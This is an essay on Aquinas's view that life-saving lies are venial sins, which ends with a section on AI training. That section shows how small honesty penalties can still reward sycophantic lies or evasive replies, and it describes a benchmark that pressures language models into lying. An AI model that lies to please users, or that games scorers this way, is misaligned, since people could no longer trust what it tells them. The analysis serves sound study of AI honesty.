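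Swearing solemnly on the Gospels is worse than swearing in conversation, because it gives more scandal and takes more deliberation, but these differences only make the perjury graver. The angler is excused only if the words slip out and he does not notice that he is swearing. If he does notice, and knows that the story is false, the slip does not excuse him. The excuse would presumably also cover people who say "I swear to God" from habit, without thinking of it as an oath, though they might still be guilty of carelessness.

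### Whether every lie is mortal for the perfect

Medieval theologians asked whether the way of life of "the perfect" could make a small lie mortal, as an oath can. The term could mean people of outstanding virtue, or monks, friars and bishops, whose vows or office committed them to seeking perfection. Augustine had suggested that a precept binds the perfect never to lie or even want to. An objector in question 110 concludes that every lie they tell is mortal, and that everyone else's lies must be too, since otherwise the perfect would be worse off than ordinary people.

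Twelfth-century discussions did not always distinguish between speakers. According to Dedek, Peter of Poitiers, who taught in Paris from 1167, held that any lie told for a neighbour's welfare or as a joke is at least a venial sin, and that a lie told out of duplicity is mortal. He counted the Hebrew midwives' lie as venial.

William of Auxerre, who denied that jokes are properly lies, did make the distinction because of his general theory of sin. He thought that people always sin out of *libido*, a selfish desire to enjoy some created thing apart from God, and that nobody could break a divine command without it. So he judged a perfect man's life-saving lie by how much the man loved temporal things, and allowed the imperfect man, who is less free from such love, to tell it.

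It is odd that, on William's theory, the same desire both makes an act sinful and permits it. He may have thought that nobody can demand that ordinary people show a detachment they have not reached. But that is a reason to blame them less, and does not show that they may lie.

When Aquinas discusses defendants, an objector points out that civil law allows a man on trial for his life to bribe his opponent. In New Advent's *Sins committed against justice*, a translation of II-II q.69, Aquinas replies that the man sins, but that the law leaves the sin unpunished. Accepting death rather than sinning is an act of perfect virtue, which human law does not require because few people have it. Aquinas therefore treats ordinary weakness as a reason for the state to withhold punishment, whereas William treats it as a reason to allow the lie.

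Alexander of Hales used the idea of *libido* to reach a milder conclusion that does not depend on who is speaking. He held that intending to deceive someone for a neighbour's benefit is not a mortal sin. An objector argued that all lies come from *libido*, which Augustine defined as preferring temporal goods to eternal ones, and that this preference is mortal sin. Alexander answered that the word has more than one sense, and that jocose lies need not come from *libido* in Augustine's sense. He did not give the other sense, but Dedek notes that one manuscript defines it as a wish for pleasure, or self-indulgence. This is a better answer than William's, because it allows a person to want something temporal without putting it above God. But the officious lie fits awkwardly into Alexander's scheme, because he defined malicious lies as those told with intent to deceive, and an officious liar also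 intends to deceive.

Aquinas calls the view that every lie of the perfect is mortal unreasonable. His argument, in the reply to the fifth objection in *Lying*, applies the rule about circumstances:

1. No circumstance makes a sin infinitely worse unless it turns the sin into another kind.
2. Who the sinner is does not do this, except perhaps through something attached to him, such as a vow that the act breaks.
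3. An officious or jocose lie breaks no such vow.
4. So an officious or jocose lie is not mortal in the perfect, except perhaps because it gives scandal.

The third step makes sense if Aquinas is thinking of the vows of poverty, chastity and obedience that monks and friars take. A friar who secretly keeps money breaks his vow of poverty, so his act is a different kind of sin from a layman's stinginess, but he breaks no vow by falsely praising a dull dinner. If someone had privately vowed never to lie, even his false compliments might be mortal sins on Aquinas's principles.

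Aquinas points out that Augustine introduced his precept with the words "unless perhaps", and suggests that it may concern only the danger of scandal.

This argument refutes a stricter view, which Aquinas attributes only to "some", but not the view of William, who thought that a perfect man's lie could be venial. Aquinas relies on the third article to oppose William's leniency towards the imperfect, arguing there that no lie is permissible for anyone.

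The objector was partly right that the perfect are worse off, because Aquinas holds that a more excellent person sins more gravely by the same act. According to the Catholic Treasury Network's summary, this is because such a person has more resources for avoiding sin, shows more ingratitude for greater gifts, acts against his own station and gives greater scandal. Aquinas limits this to deliberate sins (I-II q.73 a.10). Sins that take people unawares count less against the virtuous, because the virtuous take more care to prevent them. A holy abbot who plans an officious lie therefore deserves more blame than a merchant who plans the same lie, but less than the merchant if both blurt it out, though the lie is not mortal for either of them.

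### Judges and teachers

Aquinas makes an exception for judges and teachers, whose lies can be mortal because their office obliges them to uphold the truth. The two English translations differ on whom he means. In the older one, he means perfect people who also hold such a post, while in *Lying* he seems to mean judges and teachers generally. The Latin slightly favours the older reading, but in both the duty comes from the office, so it applies to a married judge but not to a hermit.

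Aquinas's exception covers only lies told *in iudicio vel doctrina*, "in judging or teaching". A judge who falsely tells a colleague that he enjoyed the opera sins as lightly as anyone else. But he sins mortally if he lies in the court record, saying that a document arrived on Monday when it arrived on Tuesday, after the deadline. Between friends, the day a letter arrived usually makes no difference. The judge's office makes it matter, because somebody's rights depend on what he records. Aquinas does not explain how an office differs from other facts about a person, but it seems to work like a vow, giving the speaker a duty that the lie violates along with truthfulness.

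The exception adds less for teachers than it seems to, because a lie that corrupts someone's knowledge of a subject is already mortal whoever tells it. It probably matters most at the edges of a subject, as when a teacher kindly tells a weak student that his proof is correct when it is not. A fellow student who said the same would be giving false encouragement about one exercise, which may not be serious. But the weak student relies on the teacher to find his mistakes, so the teacher's kindness defeats the purpose of his job. Still, calling the teacher's lie mortal seems severe if the mistake is trivial and he will correct it next week, and Aquinas does not say whether the exception has a lower limit.

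His reason also applies to offices other than the two he names. A notary who certifies a false date is in the same position as the judge.

### Lying to a judge

An office can also create duties for the people who must answer to it. In the first article on defendants, an objector argues that a guilty man who denies his crime to escape execution tells only an officious lie. The objector reasons that if lying to save someone else's life is officious, so is lying to save one's own, since a person has a stronger duty to himself. In New Advent's translation, Aquinas replies that such a lie is not *purely* officious, because it has "an admixture of the pernicious lie". He does not dispute that a lie told to save oneself can be officious, which is some evidence that the term is not limited to lies told for other people.

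The defendant's lie is harmful because the judge is his superior in this matter and has a right to the truth. It also wrongs the accuser, who faces punishment if he fails to prove the charge. The lie is therefore a mortal sin, even though the defendant tells it only to save his life.

A defendant's duty to answer a judge depends on whether the judge has the right to ask. The judge may question a man about a crime if the man is already in disgrace for it, or if there are definite signs or partial proof of his guilt. Otherwise the defendant need not answer, and may appeal or escape the question in some other way, but he may not lie or use trickery. Aquinas doesn't say whether such a lie would be a mortal or a venial sin. It would presumably be venial, since it would deprive the judge of nothing he had a right to.

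This distinction also applies to the man at the door in 1942, whose questioners were officials. Aquinas holds that a defendant owes a judge the truth only about what the judge can justly ask, and later in the same question he compares an unjust death sentence to the violence of robbers. In II-II q.70, on false evidence (CCEL translation), he adds that preventing a man from injuring someone is not doing anything against that man. The searchers' authority therefore gives them no claim to the truth, and the lie remains venial, though for Aquinas it is still forbidden, as it would be if the man were talking to robbers.

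## Whether a lightly blamed lie is ever the right choice

Many readers find this verdict on the man at the door hard to accept. If his fault is so slight, and the family will die unless he commits it, it seems he ought to lie and Aquinas should have said so. Part of the difficulty is that "he did nothing very bad" can express any of four judgements.

### Four verdicts on the same lie

Grotius in effect held that there is nothing wrong with telling a falsehood to someone who has no right to the truth, so doing so is permitted. In the manual that Feser quotes, Connell describes theologians who held that a false answer to someone unjustly trying to force out a secret is a falsehood but not a lie. Connell called this opinion "truly probable", which in a Catholic manual means that it has respectable support, and warned those who accept it not to abuse it. The 1994 version of the Catechism came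 close to this opinion. As Atkins notes, it defined a lie as leading into error someone "who has the right to know the truth", words that the revised text leaves out.

An act is justified if the reasons for it make it the right choice despite what counts against it, as when a surgeon amputates a leg. Egerton raises the possibility that a lie can be justified, with the example of a woman whose "yes" saved a child from Auschwitz. He quotes John Henry Newman's summary of an argument by Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century moral theologian. On this argument, if one cause has two immediate effects, and the good effect is equal in value to the bad one, a person may intend the good and permit the bad. The argument does not fit the lie at the door. The man's false statement is his act, not an effect of it, and he does more than permit the searchers' false belief, since he needs them to have it.

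A wrong act is excused if the person's state at the time removes or reduces his blame, as panic reduces the blame of the clerk who names a colleague.

An act is forbidden but lightly blamed if it is always wrong, yet acts of that kind deserve little blame even when the person has no excuse. Aquinas's officious lie is such an act unless one of his three grounds makes it mortal. Suppose the man has expected the searchers for months and has calmly rehearsed his answer. He can't plead fear or haste, but his lie is still venial, because its lightness comes from the type of act and not from how he came to do it.

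| Verdict | Was lying the right choice? | Is the man to blame? | What should he do next time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Yes, and nothing counts against it | No | He may do the same |
| Justified | Yes, although something counts against it | No | The same, if he has nothing better |
| Excused | No | Not at all, or less than he would otherwise be | Something else |
| Forbidden but lightly blamed | No | Yes, a little | Something else |

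A lie to the searchers stays in the last row even if they have no right to the truth. A defender of the ban, writing in the online journal Public Discourse, agrees that nobody owes the truth to a murderer at the door and that lying to him need not be unjust. On this view, the ban still applies because it rules out any false assertion meant to deceive, not only unjustified ones.

### Forbidden, but not against the law

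Aquinas says that a venial sin is outside the law and not against it. If so, no law prohibits an officious lie, and it is hard to see what forbidding one could mean. The puzzle gets worse in I-II q.92 a.2, where he says that law permits indifferent acts and that slightly bad acts can also be called indifferent.

Lawrence Dewan (1997), in *St. Thomas, Lying, and Venial Sin*, accepts that no law prohibits a venial sin, and translates *praeter legem* as "out of step" with the law. To explain how an officious lie can still be wrong, he turns to the word *illicitus*, which Aquinas uses of lies told to save someone. Dewan points out that *licet*, "it is allowed", is not related to *lex*, "law", and seems closer to *liber*, "free". An illicit act is one that a person should not do, whether or not a law prohibits it. Aquinas can therefore say without contradiction that no law prohibits the officious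 lie and that nobody should tell one.

Dewan thinks some interpreters try to clear the life-saving lie of all blame because they have not understood how small a fault a venial sin is. He cites a doctoral dissertation that compared the man at the door to an actor, and an article by Kenneth Kemp and Thomas Sullivan that tried to show that the man's words are not an assertion. He thinks both blur the classification of sins to escape a very mild judgement. To show how mild it is, he quotes a comparison from *De Malo*. A doctor would advise against both poison and rich food that is hard to digest, but poison is contrary to life, whereas the rich food only hinders good health. Aquinas compares murder and theft to the poison, and lies told to please or help a neighbour to the rich food.

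A strict reader may think Dewan concedes too much. Aquinas quotes Ecclesiasticus against telling any sort of lie, and he preached that the commandment against false witness prohibits them all, so officious lies seem to be prohibited too.

One way out is to take "against the law" as short for "against the love that the law exists to protect". An officious lie would then break a prohibition without being against the law in Aquinas's special sense. But Grisez thinks this reading makes the phrase empty. It seems better to rely on the fact that Aquinas never mentions a law when he argues that every lie is a sin. A lie is wrong because its object is bad, and it would be wrong even if nobody had ever prohibited it. There are no exceptions because the object of a lie is the same on every occasion. "Forbidden", in the fourth verdict, means that the act is never a good choice.

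The passage about indifferent acts does not show that a lightly blamed lie can be the right choice. Aquinas is listing how a lawgiver treats different sorts of act, and a lawgiver can sensibly leave slight faults unpunished, as the civil law did with the defendant who bribed his opponent.

### Why not commit a small fault for a great good?

Dewan himself raises the objection that refusing to lie might be a terrible fault. He asked a philosopher friend, a Christian, who was inclined to think that it might.

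Dewan answers that the challenge wrongly pictures a moral agent as "an engineer of reality" who arranges the world to get the best results. In Aquinas's picture, people come into a world whose natures and purposes God has already given, and their task is to co-operate with him. Speech is one of those natures, so nobody should misuse it. Someone who refuses to commit venial sins extends the friendship with God that rules out mortal sins to small matters as well.

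He also explains why people lie in such cases. Aquinas taught that venial sin was impossible before the Fall, when Adam's appetites obeyed his reason. Someone today may lie to the searchers because he "just cannot stand the thought" of good people dying. That may be true of many people, but not of the man who has rehearsed his answer. He may be calm, and lie because he has concluded that the family's lives matter more.

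Somebody else asked Dewan why a lie could not be a weapon of self-defence, like a gun. He replied that lies are not suitable weapons, and compared using one to committing fornication to escape death. In his view, force has a natural connection with stopping an attacker, and amputation with saving a body, but lying has none with saving a life. This is weak as an independent argument, because false words can stop a killer as surely as a blow, and some blows fail. The reply works only if a lie, unlike a blow, is already bad in its object.

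Dewan concedes that, without the doctrine of the Fall, someone might reasonably regard harmless lies as an inevitable human failing, to be avoided where possible but not taken very seriously. He allows that a philosopher without revelation might even say there is reason to misuse speech when a life depends on it. An argument from integrity may persuade a non-believer that there is something wrong with the man's lie, but without trust in a God who provides for the family, it is much harder to persuade him that the man should let them die rather than tell it.

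### The reward of the midwives

The Hebrew midwives are a natural test of the fourth verdict, because they lied and God rewarded them, though Aquinas says the reward was not for the lie. Pharaoh had ordered them to kill newborn boys. They let the boys live, and when he asked why, they said that Hebrew women gave birth before a midwife could arrive.

The order of events supports Aquinas. The midwives had already spared the boys by the time Pharaoh questioned them, so a reader can praise the rescue without approving the lie. The man in 1942 had likewise already done his best deed when he took the family in. But the midwives' lie also protected the rescue, since Pharaoh would presumably have found more obedient midwives if he had learned the truth. Aquinas himself says that the lie came from their benevolence.

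Aquinas thinks a good will can produce a bad act. In *Lying* he says the same of Judith, who lied to the enemy general Holofernes. Scripture praises her for her desire to save her people, for whom she risked her life, although that desire led her to do things she should not have done. He contrasts such people with models of perfect virtue, who he thinks did not lie at all. He says Jacob, for instance, was speaking prophetically when he told his father that he was Esau. This explanation looks rather convenient, and Aquinas suggests that even Judith's words might have been true in some mystical sense. He does not suggest this about the midwives' words, so they are his clearest example of people who lied and still deserved praise.

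Dewan takes Aquinas's remark that the midwives' outward act might merit a temporal reward to mean that God may have given them earthly houses for the lie itself. On that reading God rewarded a sin, which is hard to reconcile with the third article. Dewan notes, however, that for Aquinas earthly goods are not rewards in the proper sense. Aquinas may mean only that the act could bring some earthly benefit because it helped the infants, even though it was a lie.

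None of this shows that the midwives were right to lie. Augustine, whom Dewan quotes, concluded that their motive deserves praise but their action does not. Dewan likewise holds that the man at the door should not lie, though most good people, and even most saints, would lie in his place, and God will reward their charity with eternal life.

### Clem's dilemma

For Dewan the man could have avoided sinning, though few people would have managed it. Clem (2021), in *Lying to the Nazi at the Door*, denies that he could. Matthew Levering, a theologian who reviewed Clem's later book in The Living Church's *An Honest Grasp of Lying and Ethics*, gives the reasoning, which runs roughly:

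1. If the man stays silent or offers a feeble half-truth, he will rouse the searchers' suspicion and be responsible for the family's capture and death.
2. If he lies, he sins venially.
3. He has no other option.
4. So he sins whatever he does, and lying is the least sinful thing he can do.

Clem thinks the case shows a tragic side of life in a fallen world, where other people's sins can leave someone with "no choice but to perform some morally defective action" (quoted in Levering). Clem does not conclude that the lie is good or right, or that it is not a lie. Levering adds that Clem does not want a category of "virtuous lying", because he values simplicity of speech and thinks a lie violates a debt of truth to the hearer.

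Levering says Dewan comes very close to this position. They do agree about how grave the lie is. But calling an act forbidden normally implies that the person should have done something else, and Clem thinks there was nothing better to do. This makes his verdict unstable. If every alternative is worse, a reasonable person will choose the lie, and Clem can say little to distinguish it from a justified lie except that it is a "sin".

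### Whether the man had another way out

Aquinas ends his reply on life-saving lies by saying that people may prudently hide the truth "by some sort of dissimulation". The English word is confusing because the same translation uses "dissimulation" for the vice of *simulatio*, or lying by one's conduct. Aquinas's example of honest concealment is Abraham, who called Sarah his sister.

Clem leaves less room for concealment because he counts equivocation, the use of true words to mislead, as lying. According to Atkins, Clem would say that Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop, lied if he told persecutors looking for him that Athanasius was not far away. Clem gives the same verdict on a Dutch Christian who told the Nazis that the Jews were under the table, when they were beneath the floorboards under it. Brower's account of indirect assertion suggests the same conclusion. But Aquinas clears Abraham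 of lying, though he did much the same thing as Athanasius, so on Aquinas's terms the man at the door has more options than Clem allows.

Coyle lists several alternatives to lying. The man could say that there are Jews somewhere in the village and that he heard them a few nights ago. He could offer the searchers food, invite them in as a bluff, or stall them by communicating only in sign language while the family leaves by the back door. As a last resort he could use force. Coyle is uneasy about the first option, because he thinks the line between misleading and lying can be "wafer thin". He adds that real searchers would be more likely to order the man aside than to question him, and would search the house whatever he said. That may be so, but Clem needs only one case in which a lie would work and nothing else would.

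Suppose the man has run out of evasions and can only lie or stay silent. Clem's argument then depends on the claim that silence would be a serious sin. The man has a duty to protect the family, but Coyle objects that no duty can require an immoral act. *Elements of Moral Theology*, the Jacques Maritain Center textbook, gives a reason. Duties to act do not bind at all times, and a person sins by omission only while the duty binds. If the man can protect the family only by sinning, the duty no longer binds him. Clem could reply that silence in answer to a direct question amounts to a "yes". It does have the same effect, but the man does not want the searchers to understand him, and his silence is not unlawful. Someone who still thinks he has betrayed the family is probably assuming that we must commit a small sin to prevent a great harm, which Aquinas denies.

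Aquinas also discusses people who seem bound to sin whatever they do (I-II q.19 a.6, in the CCEL translation). One man seeks vainglory, and sins whether he does his duty for that reason or neglects it. Another has a mistaken conscience through his own fault, and his will is bad as long as the mistake lasts. Aquinas says that neither is in a dilemma, because the first can give up his motive and the second can correct his mistake. He does not consider someone trapped by other people's sins. But he says that in moral matters, as in logic, one absurdity leads to others, which suggests that a person cannot be forced to sin unless he has already done wrong. The man at the door has done no wrong, so he has no fault to give up. Clem has to say that the searchers' sin is enough to trap the man, and it is hard to see how a sin he cannot escape could be voluntary.

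Aquinas does accept, as Dewan explains, that people cannot abstain from all venial sins taken together, though they should intend to abstain from each one. Clem's sense of tragedy fits this view better than it fits the scene at the door. Most people may be unable to go a whole life without small lies, but they never have to tell any particular one.

Aquinas also holds that nobody should commit a sin contrary to his own share in eternal happiness, even to free his neighbour from sin (II-II q.26 a.4). If so, the man can hardly sin to save his neighbour's life. Clem might answer that the rule does not cover venial lies, since only mortal sin is contrary to eternal happiness, and the wording allows that reading. But Aquinas separately says that nobody may lie to free another person from any danger at all.

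### Atkins's objections

Atkins asks what is special about lying. If a lie is a sin because it opposes truthfulness, then acts that oppose gentleness or care for creation should be sins too, and every use of force or of plastic might be venially sinful. Clem can draw a good answer from Aquinas's theory of acts. Truthfulness governs assertion, and an assertion contrary to the speaker's mind is defective by definition. Using force is not by definition a failure of gentleness, since a policeman can drag someone out of a fight without anger.

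She also asks why, if truthfulness exists for the sake of human society, respect for that purpose cannot sometimes justify a lie. This is harder to answer. Coyle grants that a lie to the searchers damages no civic friendship, because none is left between them and the household. Clem can say that the social purpose explains why truthfulness is a virtue but does not settle when we should practise it. But he then needs a reason to disregard that purpose in an extreme case, and the only one he can take from Aquinas is the claim that no end can make up for a bad object.

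Atkins thinks the biggest difficulty, at least for Catholics, is that few of them would accept the consequences. According to the Catechism, venial sin weakens charity and deserves temporal punishment, and it seems wrong to say this of Athanasius or the Dutch woman. Clem regards such sins as tiny and easily forgiven, and he could add that Aquinas denies that venial sin reduces charity at all. He could also stop counting equivocation as lying, which would clear them both. But the man at the door would then be free to equivocate too, and in many versions of the case he would no longer face a dilemma.

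She adds that if people regularly face dilemmas in which they cannot avoid sinning, Clem has started a moral debate without settling it. Clem explains how the man at the door should feel about his choice but doesn't answer his question of what to do.

### Whether light blame is a licence

Even if the fourth verdict is coherent, it may be hard to live by. Someone who hears that a lie is always wrong but hardly matters may remember only that it hardly matters. Coyle makes this objection to Clem, arguing that to sin in the expectation of forgiveness is itself a sin, and a graver one than the lie, because it destroys the sorrow that forgiveness requires. He agrees that the lie to the searchers is probably venial, but calls it "especially dangerous", since someone who doubts the value of truth in some circumstances is already on the way to losing the virtues.

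The point about forgiveness goes further than Aquinas does. He says in his question on presumption (II-II q.21) that hoping for pardon makes a sin worse if the sinner intends to go on sinning, but lighter if he intends to stop and repent, because his will is then less set on evil. Knowing that a sin is venial does not make it mortal either. Dewan quotes a passage of *De Malo* in which a man reflects that an idle word is only a venial sin, says it anyway, and still sins only venially.

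Coyle's worry about habit has more force, because Aquinas also thinks that repeated venial sins dispose people to mortal ones. But the danger comes from repetition, and a person is unlikely to face a search party more than once. If people treat light blame as permission to lie, they will probably do so with compliments and excuses, which they have occasion to make every day.

Coyle quotes Newman's statement that the Church thinks it better for all the millions on earth to die in agony than for one soul to commit one venial sin or tell "one willful untruth". This is consistent with everything Aquinas says about the lie at the door, but a scrupulous person who hears it could easily conclude that such a lie is mortal. Dewan considers that a serious mistake, and says that anyone who knowingly teaches that the life-saving lie is mortal, or that it is no sin at all, sins mortally himself, because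 he is lying about morals.

The reply to the charge of licence is that even a light fault calls for regret and amendment. According to Dewan, a person need not remember each venial sin to be forgiven. It is enough that he turns to God with a love that includes displeasure at whatever hinders that love. But he should also want to commit fewer venial sins, and he is in danger if he loses the wish to improve.

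The man at the door can regret that he saved the family by saying what he did not think, without regretting that they survived. He can also try not to need the lie again. He might find a better hiding place, or always refuse to answer officials' questions about his household, so that his silence gives nothing away. Coyle suggests that a host should warn the family in advance that he will not lie, and let them decide whether to stay. That is honest, but people with nowhere else to go would have little choice.

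If the man says he is glad he lied and sees nothing to regret, he has rejected the fourth verdict and thinks his lie was permitted or justified. If he only expects that he would do the same again, he need not have rejected it, since people can expect to fail and still wish they would not. Dewan thinks most good people are in this position. He ends with Augustine's advice to those who cannot yet give up such lies: to tell them only in strict necessity and to hope that in time they will be free even of these.

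## Grading the penalties for lying when AI systems are trained

Someone who knows that a lie is only venial may take the light blame as permission. Developers run a similar risk when they penalize an AI system for lying during training. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a vast quantity of writing and then usually refine it by reinforcement learning. In a simple version, the model produces several replies to the same message, and a scorer gives each one a number. The scorer may be a person, a program that checks the answer, or a second model that predicts which reply people would prefer. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely, and the process repeats many times. To penalize lying, the scorer lowers the score of a reply that contains a lie.

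Aquinas would not have thought a program could sin, since sin requires a will. But a developer who doesn't believe a model deserves blame can still borrow the structure of his position, in which every lie is forbidden but some are far less serious than others.

### What two developers say about white lies

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have and, by its own account, plays a crucial role in their training. Many people think it is fine to say that they love a gift they dislike, but Claude "should not even tell white lies of this kind". Anthropic wants honesty to work very much like a "hard constraint", its name for the firmest limits on Claude's behaviour, although honesty is not one of them.

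Anthropic's reasons partly resemble Aquinas's. He thought people could not live together unless they believed one another, and Anthropic argues that people need to be able to trust what increasingly capable AI systems tell them. It adds that Claude talks with so many people that a lie which seems right in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. This second reason depends on consequences, so it would be weaker for a model with only one user, while Aquinas's argument from the object of the act would be just as strong.

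The rule leaves room for tact. Suppose a pet has died of an illness that a vet could have treated earlier, and the owner asks whether he could have done something differently. Claude should not tell him that nothing could have been done, but it may point out that hindsight gives a clarity he lacked at the time. Aquinas would call this prudent concealment. Anthropic also exempts "performative assertions", which both sides know are not the speaker's own views, such as lines in a role-play or arguments in an essay that a user requested. Aquinas excuses actors for much the same reason. But Anthropic forbids misleading people with technically true statements, so Abraham's remark that Sarah was his sister, which Aquinas did not count as a lie, would break its rule.

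OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out its rules in the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) writes that by default the assistant should neither make intentionally untrue statements ("lying by commission") nor withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding ("lying by omission"). It does not allow even white lies told to make someone feel better. In its example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The assistant breaks the rule by replying that it is sure she will if he is truly sorry. It should say that it can't predict her answer, and offer to talk about rebuilding trust. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to this rule.

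OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the rule fits with another that tells the assistant to be warm. The assistant should be polite but avoid white lies "that could amount to sycophancy" (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and be against the user's best interest. Read strictly, this rules out only harmful white lies, so it is a little looser than the Model Spec itself.

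OpenAI's ban also has exceptions that Aquinas would reject. Honesty is a default that developers and users can override with explicit instructions. For example, a company may build a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and not want its customers to know. If a customer asks whether GPT-4 powers the bot, OpenAI approves the answer "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." By contrast, Anthropic says Claude may decline to confirm which model a company's product uses but should never directly deny being Claude.

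The other exception protects secrets. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst as a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission, and revealing confidential information. Suppose a model has confidential instructions never to use the word "delve", and a user quotes fragments of them to see which ones make it refuse. A refusal would give the secret away, so the model may answer "NO" when the user asks whether it has seen the words. OpenAI limits this exception to instructions explicitly marked as confidential and to dangerous information. Its position on this lie corresponds to "justified" among the four verdicts on the lie at the door.

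The nearest parallel to the searchers of 1942 is a user trying to confirm the recipe for a chemical weapon. OpenAI wants the assistant to say that it is not aware of any use for the combination of chemicals he describes, and calls this a lie of omission. If the model has that information, Aquinas would consider the statement a complete lie, and an officious one.

Neither company's rule on white lies specifies how large the training penalty should be. OpenAI says the Model Spec describes the behaviour it wants, not how it trains models to produce it. Somebody has to turn "not allowed" into scores, and a developer who thinks white lies are trivial might choose a small penalty.

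### Why a small penalty works as a price

A model can benefit from lying. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) ran several tests, including one that gave a language model the role of a salesperson, and found that dishonesty could help a model reach its goal. People who score replies may also prefer pleasant ones.

Suppose a user shows a model a dull speech he gave at a wedding last week and asks whether it was good. An honest reply that picks out the one good joke and admits that the rest dragged scores 0.6. A comforting lie that the whole speech was wonderful scores 0.9. The developer regards this as the mildest sort of lie and subtracts 0.2, which lowers its score to 0.7. The penalty only reduces the lie's advantage over the honest reply from 0.3 to 0.1, so training still makes the model more likely to tell it.

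The penalty must be more than 0.3 for the honest reply to score higher than the lie, provided the scorer catches every such lie. If it catches half of them, the lie loses half the penalty on average, so the penalty must be more than 0.6.

| Share of these lies that the scorer catches | Average score of the lie with a penalty of 0.2 | Penalty needed for honesty to win |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7 | More than 0.3 |
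| Half | 0.8 | More than 0.6 |
| One in ten | 0.88 | More than 3 |

A scorer can also mistake honest replies for lies. Suppose it catches half the lies and wrongly flags one honest reply in ten. A penalty *p* then lowers the average reward for lying by 0.5*p* and for honesty by 0.1*p*. For honesty to earn more, the difference of 0.4*p* must exceed the lie's 0.3 advantage in reward, so *p* must be more than 0.75. If the scorer flags honest replies as often as lies, no penalty is large enough.

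A very large penalty can make evasion score better than honesty. Suppose the model could also avoid the question by saying that speeches are a matter of taste, and that this reply scores 0.5 and is never flagged as a lie. With a penalty of 3, the honest reply averages only 0.3, because the scorer sometimes flags it by mistake. In this example, the honest reply has the highest average score only if the penalty is between 0.75 and 1. Anthropic counts deliberately vague answers given to placate people as a breach of honesty, so a developer who follows its rules would not want the evasion to score highest either.

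The rule that blame without permission requires follows from what the fourth verdict means:

1. If a lie is forbidden but lightly blamed, telling it is never the right choice.
2. For a model in training, the best choice is the reply with the highest average score after penalties.
3. So, for every message, every lie must end up with a lower average score than the best honest reply.
4. The gravity of the lie can therefore settle only how far below that reply it ends up.

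A developer who followed this rule would first decide how far below the honest reply each lie should finish, then work out the penalty from that. Suppose the scorer catches every lie. If the comforting lie about the speech starts at 0.9 and should finish just below the honest reply, at 0.55, it needs a penalty of 0.35. A spiteful lie, that the guests were laughing at the speaker, might start at only 0.3, because hardly anyone likes such replies. To finish far below the honest reply, at 0.1, it needs a penalty of only 0.2. The milder lie gets the larger penalty because it starts with a higher score, so the penalties may reverse Aquinas's ranking even though the final scores follow it.

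The rule also assumes that training compares each lie with the best honest reply, but many algorithms compare a reply with the average of those the model has just produced. Suppose the comforting lie scores 0.7 after the penalty of 0.2, the honest reply scores 0.6, and a rude reply scores 0.2. The average is 0.5, so training reinforces both the lie and the honest reply, and the lie more strongly because it scores higher.

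Even when the penalty obeys the rule, training can reinforce the lie at first. If the penalty brings the lie down to 0.55, the average is 0.45, so training still reinforces the lie, though less than the honest reply. As the model stops producing rude replies, the average rises past 0.55 towards 0.6, and training begins to discourage the lie. The rule therefore works in the long run, but a developer who stops training early may have a model that flatters people more often than it did at the start. To avoid reinforcing the lie at any stage, the developer has to bring it below the average of the other replies, which is 0.4 in this example, so the penalty must be more than 0.5.

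### Many small lies and one grave one

Developers usually add the penalties for separate lies into one total, which they can use to compare two versions of a model. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 for a white lie and 10 for a grave lie, such as telling a patient that a dangerous combination of drugs is safe. In a test, one version tells 150 white lies and no grave ones, for a total of 15. The other tells 30 white lies and one grave one, for a total of 13. A developer who goes by the total will prefer the second version, even though it told a grave lie.

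Aquinas rejects this kind of addition when he says that no number of venial sins amounts to a mortal one. A larger penalty for the grave lie only changes how many white lies it takes to outweigh it. The developer can instead set a separate limit on how often the model may tell grave lies, and compare white lies and other qualities only among versions that stay within it. This would rule out the version that endangered the patient, however few white lies it told.

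During training, a constraint differs less from a penalty than it sounds. A common way to enforce a limit on grave lies is to multiply the penalty for them by a weight, which the algorithm raises while the model exceeds the limit and lowers when it does not. The model is still penalized, but the developer chooses the rate of grave lies and lets the algorithm adjust the penalty, whereas with a fixed penalty the developer accepts whatever rate results.

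Testing cannot establish that a model never tells grave lies. If it tells none in 1,000 test replies, its true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, by the usual standard of 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a model that sends a million replies a day would tell about 3,000 grave lies in that time.

A separate constraint also needs a boundary between the lies it forbids and those that are only penalized, and Aquinas never fixed such a boundary. Similar lies on either side of it are treated very differently. A lie about a slightly risky drug might receive a penalty of 0.1, while one about a slightly riskier drug rules out the whole version of the model. The best arrangement is probably to keep the constraint for clear cases and give doubtful ones large penalties, which departs from Aquinas's sharp distinction.

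Small lies can also do more damage together than Aquinas's principle suggests. He was asking whether venial sins can destroy one person's charity, but a model's white lies might weaken the trust of millions of people. So the developer still needs to add up the small penalties, and may want to limit the rate of white lies too. A model might also deceive a customer through twenty trivial falsehoods in a long conversation, as the clerk in the earlier example stole a year's wages in pence. The scorer would record only trivial lies if it judged each reply separately, so it has to judge the whole conversation and needs some way to infer the system's purpose from its records.

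### Telling a lie from an error

All these penalties depend on the scorer being able to recognise a lie. A reply may be false because the model has the facts wrong, and penalising it as a lie would confuse what Aquinas calls material falsity with formal falsity. Checking the facts cannot show whether a false reply is a mistake or a lie.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compare what a model states under pressure with what it states when nothing is at stake. They collected about 1,500 cases, keeping 500 private so that developers could not train on them. Each case concerns a fact, for example whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. In one conversation, the researchers give the model a reason to state something false about the fact. In others, they ask about it neutrally three times, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral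 answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second language model identifies the answer given in each reply, and a program compares these answers. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. The benchmark separately measures whether the belief is accurate.

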